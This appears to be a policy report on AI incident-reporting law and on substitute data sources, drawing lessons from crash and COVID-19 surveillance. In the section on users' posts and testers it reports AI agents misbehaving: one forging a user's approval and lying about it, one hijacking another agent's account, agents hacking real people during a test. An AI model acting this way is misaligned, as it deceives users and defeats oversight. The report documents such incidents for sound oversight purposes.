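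Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and a Republican will remain president. Crowell & Moring expects this to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

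### One national rule or several

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at the same debate that companies operating nationwide need one consistent standard, because states may define AI products differently and the cost of complying with every state's rules falls hardest on small firms. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow.

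That estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025. It has very little bearing on incident reporting, because the three state duties are already similar and light, and small firms do not train frontier models.

A better argument for a national rule is that one office would see every report. It could notice when two companies had suffered the same failure and count each incident once. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the state reporting duties are mostly about such risks.

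One argument for state rules is that states have moved faster than Congress. California has had a reporting duty in force since January 2026, and Congress has yet to pass one. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of the federal bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use that clause in court against other state measures. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. The July bill has no time limit, so his objection applies more strongly to it.

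Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts under the ordinary rules. This approach would also protect the incident record, because state offices would keep collecting reports if an administration neglected the federal office. If that office received all the reports, its neglect could weaken the whole system. The July bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general request copies of the federal reports and sue companies that fail to file them, but it would not help if Congress repealed the reporting duty.

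On balance, the floor looks better for anyone who needs reliable counts, if the states adopt the federal definition. Some incidents would appear in several records, but analysts can remove duplicates more easily than they can find incidents that nobody reported.

### Drafting a duty so that less is lost

The simplest precaution is to keep the old duty until the new one works. NHTSA kept the previous version of the crash order in force until the day the new one took effect. One added sentence in the FRONTIER Act could do the same by delaying the ban on state reporting duties until the Under Secretary begins accepting reports.

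It would be better still if companies followed both sets of rules for three months, so that analysts could measure how much the new rules change the number of reports. In the crash example, the same 100 crashes produce 120 reports under the old rules and 85 under the new ones. Multiplying older counts by 85 ÷ 120, or about 0.71, would make them roughly comparable with newer ones, as long as the mix of minor and serious crashes stayed similar. NHTSA switched in a single day, so nobody can calculate the ratio directly.

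Legislators should also plan for a court striking down part of the law. Companies may argue that compulsory reporting violates their freedom of speech. American courts usually remove only the invalid provision and keep the rest, and the FRONTIER Act does not address what happens if one of its provisions is struck down. A court could therefore strike down the federal reporting duty but leave the ban on state duties in force, and no one would have to report. The usual remedy, a *severability clause*, would make this outcome more likely because its purpose is to preserve the rest of the law. The bill instead needs a provision that ends the ban if the federal duty is struck down. An ordinary severability clause is more useful in a state law, where it could save the reporting duty if a court rejected another part, such as the requirement to publish safety plans.

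A law can require companies to keep incident records even after their duty to report incidents ends. If companies had to preserve the logs of any event that would have been reportable, a later authority could reconstruct much of what happened during a lapse in reporting. The FRONTIER Act's section on transparency and reporting requires developers to keep audit reports for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterward, and to keep the passages they redact for five years, but it does not mention incident logs. NHTSA protected its older data by keeping earlier versions of its order enforceable. It can still seek penalties from a company that concealed a crash in 2024, even if the current rules would not cover that crash.

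What an authority publishes while a duty is in force determines what outsiders can do after it ends. NHTSA publishes individual crash reports, and companies may ask it to withhold only three items: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Researchers can recount those reports under a new definition. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would instead give Congress and the president anonymized, aggregated information once a year, starting by 1 January 2028. Yearly totals would not let researchers recount incidents, and if the duty ended in the middle of a year, that year's total might never appear. Monthly figures for each category of incident, with the number of companies that had nothing to report, would give researchers a series they could still use after the duty ended, while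 revealing almost nothing about any one company.

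## What replaced COVID-19 case reports when the duty ended

NHTSA switched to its new crash-reporting rules in a single day, so nobody could measure how much the rules changed the count. US health officials handled a larger change more carefully. The public health emergency for COVID-19 expired on 11 May 2023, after 13 renewals, and the government lost its power to require some of the data that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to track the disease. By then the old and new records had overlapped for more than two years, and CDC had published a comparison of them on 5 May.

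### What CDC could no longer require

During the emergency, laboratories had to report negative COVID-19 tests as well as positive ones. CDC needed the negative results to calculate *test positivity*, the share of tests that find the virus. If positive tests and total tests both double in a week, positivity stays the same, and the rise in positive tests probably reflects more testing. After 11 May, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could no longer require negative results, so CDC lost this check.

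CDC also stopped compiling weekly national totals of cases and deaths from state and local health departments. It ended its county ratings, called Community Levels, because they relied partly on the case totals. *COVID-19 Surveillance After Expiration of the Public Health Emergency Declaration* (Silk, Scobie and colleagues, 2023) reported that CDC kept receiving records of individual cases because COVID-19 remained a nationally notifiable disease. But states and localities were again acting under their own laws, which the Network for Public Health Law's *End of COVID-19 Public Health Emergency Brings Changes to CDC Data Collection* (2023) described as a return to a fragmented system.

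Case totals had become a poor guide to infections well before the duty ended. Laboratories reported about 17.4 million tests a week at the peak in January 2022 and fewer than one million by late April 2023. Many people were testing at home, and those results never reached a laboratory. The share of cases reported had therefore been falling for more than a year, although the legal duty had not changed.

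CDC planned to follow the disease mainly through five other kinds of data:

- hospital admissions of patients with COVID-19 per 100,000 people, the new main indicator;
- the share of emergency department visits that end in a COVID-19 diagnosis;
- test positivity at about 450 laboratories that voluntarily send in weekly totals;
- the share of all deaths in which the death certificate lists COVID-19 as a cause;
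- the amount of virus in wastewater.

CDC used a share of deaths instead of a count because death certificates take weeks to arrive, so the latest count is always too low. Suppose 50,000 people die in a week, 1,000 of them from COVID-19, and 60% of the certificates have arrived. The count is 600, which looks like a sharp fall from the week before. The share is 600 out of 30,000, or 2%, the same as it will be when every certificate is in. This works because certificates for COVID-19 deaths take about as long to arrive as the others.

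### How CDC compared the old and new records

*Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators* (Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many days other measures, such as emergency visits, ran ahead of or behind hospital admissions. For each state, it shifted a measure's data by up to 35 days in either direction to find the shift at which its rises and falls best matched those of admissions. The data covered April 2022 to March 2023.

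They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the days rank in the same order in both series and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They also correlated each series with itself a week later. This second correlation is high if the series moves smoothly and low if much of its movement is noise.

| Indicator | Timing relative to hospital admissions | Average correlation with the other indicators | Correlation with itself a week later |
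|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | – | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Emergency visits (share) | 4 days earlier | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Test positivity, voluntary laboratories | 4 days earlier | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Deaths (share), from death certificates | 8 days later | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| *Ended:* case totals | 1 day earlier | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| *Ended:* test positivity, compulsory reports | 4 days earlier | 0.48 | 0.96 |
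| *Ended:* death totals | 21 days later | 0.29 | 0.51 |

Emergency visits gave earlier warning than the case totals that CDC was giving up. Death certificates showed trends 13 days sooner than the old death totals, mainly because CDC sorts certificates by date of death, whereas the old totals used the date of report. The comparison did not include wastewater.

Scobie and colleagues also compared each lapsing series with its replacement. From October 2020 to March 2023, the correlation was 0.79 for both deaths and test positivity. From April 2022 onwards, it was 0.41 for deaths and 0.70 for positivity. The later figures are a better guide to how the replacements would perform after the emergency, because the longer period included the largest waves of the pandemic, and almost any two measures of a disease will rise and fall together through waves of that size.

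CDC replaced Community Levels with a low, medium or high rating for hospital admissions, and the two agreed for more than 99% of county ratings over 13 months. Community Levels were already based mainly on admissions, and both ratings used the same thresholds, so the agreement is not surprising, as Scobie and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the public saw a consistent rating through the change, but it is not evidence that either rating tracked infections well.

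### What makes a good proxy

Proxies are usually tested by correlation, which can stay high while the ratio between the two series changes. Each additional hospital admission per 100,000 people corresponded to 0.48 percentage points of test positivity in the voluntary laboratories between October 2020 and March 2022, and to 1.02 points in the following year. A positivity of 10% therefore meant about 21 admissions per 100,000 in the first period and about 10 in the second. An analyst who kept using the old ratio would have overestimated admissions by a factor of two. Scobie and colleagues attribute the change to a fall in testing. The ratio for deaths moved in the opposite direction, as immunity and better treatment made infections less deadly.

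*Comparative evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 laboratory testing data sources* (Kalangara, Millard and colleagues, 2026) found that national positivity in the voluntary laboratories correlated at 0.93 with the compulsory record, and that the two agreed on whether positivity was rising, falling or stable in 89% of weeks. But some laboratories reported to both, and both records leave out people who tested at home or not at all, so the correlation cannot reveal errors that the two records share.

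The leads and lags in the table come from complete data, after all the late reports had arrived. Officials watching for a warning week by week see each series later than that, so Scobie and colleagues treat their lags as minimums. CDC also moved hospital reports from a daily to a weekly schedule in May 2023, which added to the delay.

A proxy's coverage determines how small an area it can track. Hospital admissions were the only remaining data available by county. The emergency-visit system covered about 75% of visits nationwide, but participation was weak in Minnesota and Oklahoma. Some states had only one laboratory in the voluntary network, so CDC published the network's test positivity figures only by region.

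A proxy is stable if the same kinds of people and institutions supply its data every week. Kalangara and colleagues studied a federal programme that offered free tests through pharmacies to people with symptoms or a known exposure. Its median positivity was 18.5%, against 7.7% in the voluntary laboratories, and the number of areas it covered varied far more from month to month. Its weekly positivity moved in the same direction as that of the voluntary laboratories only 67% of the time. The voluntary network covered a median of 173 health service areas a month, against 929 for the compulsory system, but it drew on a consistent set of reporters, which made it more useful than a larger source whose membership kept changing.

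The remaining test is independence, meaning that the proxy would survive if the duty it replaces ended. CDC's main indicator, hospital admissions, failed this test. Hospitals reported admissions because a separate federal rule required them to, and that rule had its own expiry date.

### Six months without compulsory hospital reports

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the government's largest health insurance programmes, required hospitals to report COVID-19 data as a condition of taking part. In August 2022 it set the requirement to expire on 30 April 2024. In *COVID-19 Hospital Data Reporting* (2024), CDC told hospitals that reporting was voluntary from 1 May and strongly encouraged them to continue.

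Well over 90% of hospitals had reported voluntarily before CMS made it compulsory, a representative of the American Hospital Association recalled in The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors. That gave some reason for optimism about voluntary reporting, but hospitals had done it at the height of an emergency. Under the compulsory rule, the median share of hospitals reporting in each state also exceeded 90% from September 2020 to December 2023, according to *Extrapolating Sentinel Surveillance Information to Estimate National COVID Hospital Admission Rates*. Between May and November 2024, when reporting was voluntary, fewer than 75% of hospitals submitted data on new admissions, according to *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*.

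A fall of that size can hide an outbreak. If the reporting share drops from 92% to 72%, recorded admissions fall slightly even when actual admissions rise by a quarter.

People outside the government could not easily see which hospitals had stopped reporting, because HHS's *COVID-19 Hospital Data Coverage Summary*, which had listed compliance by type of hospital, stopped updating on 3 May 2024. Hospitals that entered the figures by hand would save the most work by stopping. *Electronic public health reporting among non-federal acute care hospitals, 2024* reports that, in a 2024 survey, 62% of hospitals reported their capacity electronically, while 84% reported cases of disease that way. Axios' *Turning point* (2024) noted that some health systems that kept reporting might combine the data for all their hospitals. That would make it impossible to tell one county's patients from another's.

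Nursing homes provide a clearer measure of how much a mandate increases reporting, because the same homes faced mandatory and voluntary reporting at the same time. In November 2024, 93% reported how many residents had received the COVID-19 vaccine, as required. Reporting was voluntary for the other two vaccines, and only 59% of homes reported on influenza and 52% on respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). *Coverage with Influenza, Respiratory Syncytial Virus, and COVID-19 Vaccines*, the source of these figures, also found that the homes reporting voluntarily were similar to nursing homes overall in size, region and the social vulnerability of their area. That is reassuring about who stops reporting, but homes with low vaccination rates may still have been less likely to report.

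The gap in compulsory hospital reporting coincided with the largest COVID-19 wave of the year. Test positivity in the voluntary laboratories peaked at 17.9% in the week ending 10 August 2024, compared with a winter peak of 6.7% (Silk, Prill and colleagues, *Respiratory Virus Activity*). It had fallen to 4% by mid-November, two weeks after compulsory reporting resumed. Officials still saw the summer wave, because it also showed in death certificates and in hospital data from states such as New York and California. In one update during the gap, CDC estimated that infections were growing or probably growing in 39 states and territories and declining in none, and cited rising levels of virus in some states' wastewater (Healthcare Purchasing News, *CDC reports low national respiratory illness activity*).

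Checking forecasts required more than knowing that a wave was under way. In June 2024, the *Scenario Projections* forecast that the heaviest burden would come in December and January. Deaths and state data showed that this timing was wrong, but the forecast could be compared with national hospital admissions only to a limited extent because so many hospitals had stopped reporting. In the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit's *Session Two Disease Impact and Virologic Surveillance Overviews*, a CDC official called the situation "not ideal".

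### Why the duty returned

In the spring of 2024, CMS proposed a new, permanent reporting duty and acknowledged that hospitals would not have to report for the five months before it could start. The final rule set the start date at 1 November, which lengthened the gap to six months.

In *CoP Requirements for Hospitals and CAHs to Report Acute Respiratory Illnesses*, part of the proposed rule, CMS argued that no other source available to CDC matched national hospital reports for speed, local detail, coverage and ease of interpretation. It also argued that the disease had not changed when the emergency ended, since admissions in January 2024 were only modestly below the peaks of July and December 2022. Officials also need records from quiet periods to recognize an unusual one, according to CMS, and they need to know how earlier waves affected hospitals to judge whether a new variant threatens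 to fill them.

Under the new duty, hospitals report weekly and may send a weekly total of new admissions and a count of occupied beds on a single day, instead of figures for every day. They must now cover RSV as well as COVID-19 and influenza. The duty applies even without a declared emergency, but HHS can require daily reports and further details during one.

CMS's *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024) also describes how the agency enforces the rule. A hospital that stops reporting receives a warning letter after each of four 28-day periods. It then has 30 days to comply before CMS may exclude it from Medicare and Medicaid. A hospital can therefore go at least 142 days without reporting before it faces exclusion, nearly as long as the gap. Exclusion is so severe that CMS has good reason to be slow to impose it, and most hospitals have good reason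 not to risk it.

### How wastewater measurement works

People infected with the virus that causes COVID-19 shed fragments of its genetic material in their faeces, often before they feel ill and sometimes without ever feeling ill. Staff at a treatment plant collect a sample of incoming sewage, usually by mixing small portions taken over 24 hours. A laboratory concentrates the sample, extracts the genetic material and counts the copies of a particular stretch of the virus's genome in each litre. This method doesn't require anyone to see a doctor, take a test or file a report on a patient.

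Rain and bathwater dilute sewage, so analysts adjust for the volume that passed through the plant and the number of people it serves:

**viral load per person = copies per litre × litres per day ÷ people served**

Suppose a plant serves 100,000 people, takes in 40 million litres a day and finds 200,000 copies per litre. The load is 80 million copies per person per day. If heavy rain doubles the flow and halves the concentration, the load stays the same. Some laboratories instead adjust for dilution by measuring a harmless pepper virus, which people pass after eating peppers, to estimate roughly how much of the sample is human waste.

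Converting the load into a number of infections requires knowing how much an average infected person sheds, which is very uncertain. Shedding varies enormously between people and over the course of an infection, and some of the material breaks down in the sewers. The plant in the example receives 8 trillion copies a day. If an infected person sheds 8 billion copies a day on average, 1,000 people are infected, and if the average is 800 million, 10,000 are. But if the load doubles in two weeks, infections have roughly doubled in either case, as long as average shedding stayed the same. Wastewater data are therefore much better for tracking trends than for counting infections. The measures that Silk and colleagues list for CDC's wastewater system include the level at each site, the percentage change over 15 days and the mix of variants, but no estimate of the number of people infected.

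Wastewater levels can't be reliably compared over time if the average amount of virus that infected people shed changes, or if the testing method does. A new variant that causes people to shed more virus raises the reading without any extra infections, and a mutation in the part of the genome that the test detects can lower it. Laboratories recover different fractions of the virus from the same sewage, so switching testing companies can make the measured level jump suddenly. In the autumn of 2023, CDC moved its national testing contract from Biobot Analytics to Verily, and a dispute over the award interrupted sampling at some sites. Sites also join and leave the system, which shifts the national average even if levels stay the same at every plant. Health departments decide how often their sites take samples, and homes with septic tanks never appear in the data.

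CDC deals with much of this by comparing each site only with its own past readings. It calculates a separate baseline for each combination of site and laboratory method and reports how far each new reading is above it. A change of laboratory therefore starts a new baseline instead of producing a false surge. However, a new combination needs weeks of samples before its readings can be interpreted, and the readings no longer show whether one city has more virus than another. The method also does not correct for a new variant, because a variant would change the readings at every site at once.

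### Preparing for the end of a duty

Officials have to choose proxies while the duty is still in force, because that is the only time they can check them properly. After May 2023, 41 of 56 states and other jurisdictions kept sending test results to the old compulsory system voluntarily, but the number fell until CDC shut the system down in September 2024. Kalangara and colleagues left these later results out of their evaluation. CDC also has a smaller hospital network, COVID-NET, that gathers detailed data on COVID-19 admissions in 98 counties, and researchers have built a model that estimates national rates from it. They could test that model only because the compulsory hospital record covered more than three years.

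Using several proxies is safer when they can fail for different reasons. Test positivity depends on who gets tested, emergency visits depend on who seeks care, and wastewater depends on how much virus people shed. When all of them rise together, as most did in the summer of 2024, a real increase in infections is by far the most likely cause. A new source that draws on the same laboratories as an existing one adds much less confidence. An authority that loses its AI incident reports would likewise need to check whose behaviour could distort each substitute.

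CDC documented its changes of method fairly well. It explained the 2023 changes in two papers before they took effect, and set new thresholds for each indicator to correspond to the old admission levels. It also keeps separate archives of hospital data from the compulsory period and from the voluntary months of 2024, which makes the break clear. Its home page was harder to follow. In May 2024 the main hospital figure changed from a national count of admissions to a rate per 100,000 people from COVID-NET, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Hospitals no longer required to report COVID-19 data*. Readers could not compare the new figure directly with April's.

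The most durable replacement may be data on emergency visits, which flow automatically from hospitals' electronic records to health departments and then to CDC, in some cases within 24 hours of the visit. By 2024 the system covered 78% of non-federal emergency departments, and hospitals had nothing more to do once they were connected. When CMS proposed the new reporting duty, it also asked whether the same automatic feed could be extended to patients admitted to hospital and eventually replace the weekly reports.

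## Other sources that can reveal AI incidents

American emergency departments automatically send data on COVID-19, but no similar feed exists for AI incidents. If reporting duties lapsed, officials would have to rely on records that journalists, users, victims, companies, courts and researchers keep for their own reasons. Some of these records have steady contributors and would continue without any law, but others would stop when the reporting duties did.

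### Press reports

A small nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit news articles, and editors group the articles about one event under one number. Sidhu and colleagues describe a leaderboard that encourages submissions. The editors accept alleged harms and near misses as well as confirmed harm. The staff advise readers to treat the database as representative of "public incidents", not of everything known in the industry.

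The database gained 101 entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*). It gained 108 in the next quarter by Atherton's count, and 109 in the quarter after that, going by the entry numbers. From May to July 2026 it gained 148 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

The latest quarter therefore looks more than a third worse than the one before it, but much of the difference comes from how editors spent their time. Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, then searched for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. Of the first 122 entries in the batch, only 41 are dated within that quarter. One entry concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021.

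For the same reason, totals for past years keep growing, as Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). TechRound (2026) reported 346 cases for 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes. Between May and July 2026, editors added at least 37 more events from 2025. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, found that reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The long-term rise is probably real, but the most recent year's total is always lower than it will be later. Abraham and colleagues calculated that incidents involving driverless cars were reported after an average of 170 days.

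The database would keep running if a reporting law ended, since it needs only journalists, donors and volunteers. But it would lose coverage of familiar harms, because a newspaper that covered the first cloned-voice scam in its city may ignore the tenth.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates most of this work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of September 2025. A news service called Event Registry scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. One language model discards events that look unrelated to any incident or hazard, and a larger model checks the rest. The models then read the individual articles, and each event gets the label that most of its articles support. Another model writes a summary and merges the event with earlier ones that seem to be the same.

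The monitor's software processes events that are one to four days old, so the monitor is months faster than the AI Incident Database. But because this window is so short, an article that appears after the four days is likely to become a separate entry, and a scandal that stays in the news for months may be counted several times.

The methodology gives two conflicting daily averages for new incidents and hazards, about 10 and about 30. The higher one seems closer, because the monitor's running total grew by roughly 33 entries a day between mid-September and 3 December 2026. The total rose from about 17,048, on one of the monitor's entry pages, OECD (2025), to about 19,565, on the front page of OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

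Many of the monitor's new entries report what people have said about AI. Of the 17 newest entries on 3 December, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings or advice. They included Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction, a speech by the Greek prime minister to students about deepfakes, and a notice from the Danish central bank. Only one of the nine, a set of AI-driven attacks on Greek ministries that security staff stopped, was a near miss in the ordinary sense. Three of the eight incidents were newly filed lawsuits. The monitor can also combine many incidents into one entry. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry for more than 300 incidents that a British research group had counted in July.

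These counts measure media attention as much as harm. According to the monitor's front page, incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the entries into 14 themes and found that some had a growing share of coverage, some had a shrinking share, and some came and went. A share may shrink because there is less harm, or only because editors have moved on to a newer subject.

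The monitor would continue if a reporting duty ended, but its data series already has one break, because it used older sorting methods before November 2024. Staff have been relabelling the earlier entries. Changing the language model could cause another break. The 2025 version used OpenAI's models to sort the news, including news about OpenAI.

### Users' posts

People who use AI agents at work often post screenshots when an agent does something alarming. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, collects such posts from the social network X in its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe the prototype. They were looking for *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer or user does not share, and for related behaviour such as openly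 ignoring an instruction. The process had four steps:

1. A search for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. It returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.
2. A cheap language model removed the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
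4. Software and a manual check merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

In one incident, a coding agent wrote itself a message approving a website's launch, launched the site, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. In a second incident, an agent that had lost access to a chat service took over another agent's account to keep posting. No law would require a company to report events this small, and newspapers seldom cover them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database.

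Most of the evidence is moderate. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5, only one received 8, and none received 9. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the model's agreement with their joint rating was 0.77. The test was very small, but it shows that the model scores posts much as an expert would. Neither the model nor an expert can tell whether a screenshot is genuine.

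The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI by a factor of 1.3, so more complaints about AI can't explain all of the growth. But several companies released more capable coding agents during those months, and nobody knows how many hours people spent using them, so the rate of misbehaviour per hour could have risen, stayed flat or fallen.

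The observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The OECD monitor's entry calls this a record surge, but 306 is slightly below the 319 of February and March. Either the observatory had changed its method by the summer, making the figures not comparable, or July returned to the late-winter level. Publicity may also explain part of the rise, since the Hugging Face breach became public on 16 July and users were then more likely to notice and post odd behaviour.

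IT之家 gives a total of 1,664 incidents for 2026, but some of these may date from 2025. The observatory began tracking in November 2025, according to *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian summary of a Guardian article.

Most people who post these cases are software developers (Eastern Eye, 2026). A nurse whose scheduling assistant ignores an instruction, or a programmer whose employer forbids sharing screenshots, is much less likely to appear. The main advantage is speed, since software can collect a post within minutes. The observatory does not depend on a reporting law, but it needs a British grant and permission to search X. X belongs to the same corporate group as xAI, whose chatbot Grok appears in the data.

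### Victims and government testers

An organization that an AI agent has attacked can record the damage independently of the developer. On 27 July, 11 days after disclosing a breach, Hugging Face published a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions that the intruders had taken over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The reconstruction included the channel that the agents had improvised from public text-sharing and file-sharing sites to keep track of their work. Anyone could compare the reconstruction with what OpenAI had published.

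Victims can report a break-in only if they know about it. The Australian agency that runs Medicare learned of its breach from OpenAI 84 days later, and a victim that does notice a break-in may not recognize the intruder as an AI agent. Victims' reports therefore overrepresent technically skilled organizations and attacks that are easy to detect. These reports would probably continue if AI reporting duties ended, because victims report break-ins under cybersecurity and privacy laws that apply whoever the attacker is. Officials would have to add a question to the reporting forms about whether AI was involved.

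Government testers see more of what an agent does because they run the tests themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of unsanctioned action in July. Știrile ProTV also mentions a "serious incident" that the institute found in August, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran a hacking campaign against real people during a cybersecurity test. The two reports may overlap, so adding them together could count the same incident twice.

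A tester also knows how many times it ran each test, so it can report a rate, such as 19 cases in ten test runs, which newspapers and social media cannot. This rate comes from difficult hacking tests, and ordinary use would produce a far lower one. The institute's work can continue without a reporting duty, but it needs a government budget and early access to companies' models, which the companies can withdraw.

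### What developers publish

Developers publish three kinds of documents that can describe incidents. A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes the tests it passed and failed. A threat report describes misuse the company detected and stopped, such as the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Collections of incident cases are newer, and the best known is OpenAI's, with 19 cases.

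These accounts contain details that no outsider could know, including what the model wrote in its reasoning. But a threat report covers only the user accounts that a company caught, and companies publish system cards on their own schedule. Nobody running a downloaded open model produces any of the three.

Disclosures also arrive in clusters. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, a software developer's blog, attributes Anthropic's review of its own tests to the publicity about OpenAI's breach. Drug regulators call this pattern *stimulated reporting*: after a warning about a side effect, doctors send in a burst of reports about cases they had ignored. The incidents Anthropic found had happened before its review began, but a chart of disclosures by date would show them as a sudden outbreak in late July.

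A company may also change the behaviour that produces incidents. After disclosing its breaches on 30 July, Anthropic said it had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If it disclosed fewer such incidents in August, the most likely reason would be that it ran fewer tests. Readers of a company's case list need to know how much testing it did in the same period.

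Developers publish some figures on continuous harms, or *standing conditions*. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It gave a separate figure of 0.15% for users whose conversations contained explicit indicators of suicidal planning. Gomez and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found a severe potential for disempowerment (roughly, a user giving up their own judgement to the chatbot) in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The proportion rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

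These are the only records that come close to measuring how common such harms are, because only a company can search all its conversations, or a random sample of them, including the ones that went well. But the two companies measured different things in different units. Suppose that 100,000 people each hold 20 conversations in a week, and that 70 of them show signs of distress in one conversation each. Then 0.07% of users show signs of distress, but only 0.0035% of conversations do. OpenAI's own data show a similar gap between units, since messages that suggested psychosis or mania were 0.01% of all messages. Anyone comparing two companies, or one company in two years, has to check that the unit is the same.

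OpenAI and Anthropic publish these studies voluntarily. A lapse in reporting law would not end the studies directly, but companies might have less reason to do them, since they could no longer cite them as evidence that they take their legal duties seriously.

### Courts, insurers and complaints

Lawyers who use chatbots sometimes file documents that cite cases that do not exist. Courts are unusually good at catching these errors, because the opposing side has a strong incentive to check each citation, and a judge who finds a false one usually writes about it in a public ruling. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a list of these rulings, which had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. The AI Incident Database also contains many of them, including a case against the city of Aberdeen in which a court reportedly sanctioned four lawyers. The rulings do not depend on any AI law,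 and they often appear within weeks or months. They reveal little about errors in contracts and letters, which no opponent checks.

Lawsuits over injuries are a slower source. The New Mexico Department of Justice sued xAI over sexual images of children that Grok had allegedly generated, and parents from eight states sued Google over Gemini's effects on schoolchildren. Both suits appeared in the OECD monitor at the start of December. A complaint gives one side's account, and the case may take years or settle before a court decides whether that account is true. Discovery, when each side must hand over documents, can reveal internal records that no reporting law covers. But people sue when they can identify a defendant who can pay, so lawsuits overrepresent large companies and severe injuries.

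Insurance claims have an unusual strength because insurers also record how much activity they cover. In a 2024 study, researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re and at Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of claim | Waymo's cars | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
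| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% fewer |

Liability claimants have a financial reason to come forward, so the share of crashes reported is probably high and does not depend on Waymo's goodwill. But Waymo supplied the mileage, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. Liability claims also omit some crashes, such as those in which the other driver was clearly at fault, and some claims take years to settle.

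No comparable study exists for chatbots or AI agents, because few policies covered them separately. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, released optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026 and let insurers stop covering some of the harm from generative AI. If an insurer adopts them, its claims for AI errors will fall even if the number of errors does not.

American medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, and the reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Boris Babic and colleagues examined the reports on about 950 devices with AI functions for a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, and found the system insufficient for judging their safety. The report form works for a part that breaks, but poorly for software that has gradually become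 less accurate because the hospital's patients have changed. The AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports, can be slow to add medical cases. An AI-enabled navigation system allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, and the case entered the database three years later.

Software flaws also have a public list, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each flaw a number. A flaw in an AI product is a hazard, and most flaws never lead to an incident, so the list is useful mainly as an early warning. The number of listed flaws rises when more people search for them, even if software is no worse. Companies all over the world use the list every day, but in April 2025 it depended on one government's budget. The American government's contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the list, came within a day of expiring that month before officials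 extended it.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Federal Trade Commission also collect fraud complaints from the public. Someone who lost money to a caller who sounded like their daughter may not know that software cloned her voice. The editors of the AI Incident Database use words such as "purportedly" in the titles of many such cases because nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. Twenty-seven of the 148 entries in the database's latest batch concern scams, and complaints to the authorities must be many times more numerous. Investigators could estimate the share that involve AI by examining a random sample of complaints. Without that estimate, a rise in fraud complaints is only weak evidence that AI fraud is rising.

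### Decoys and repeated tests

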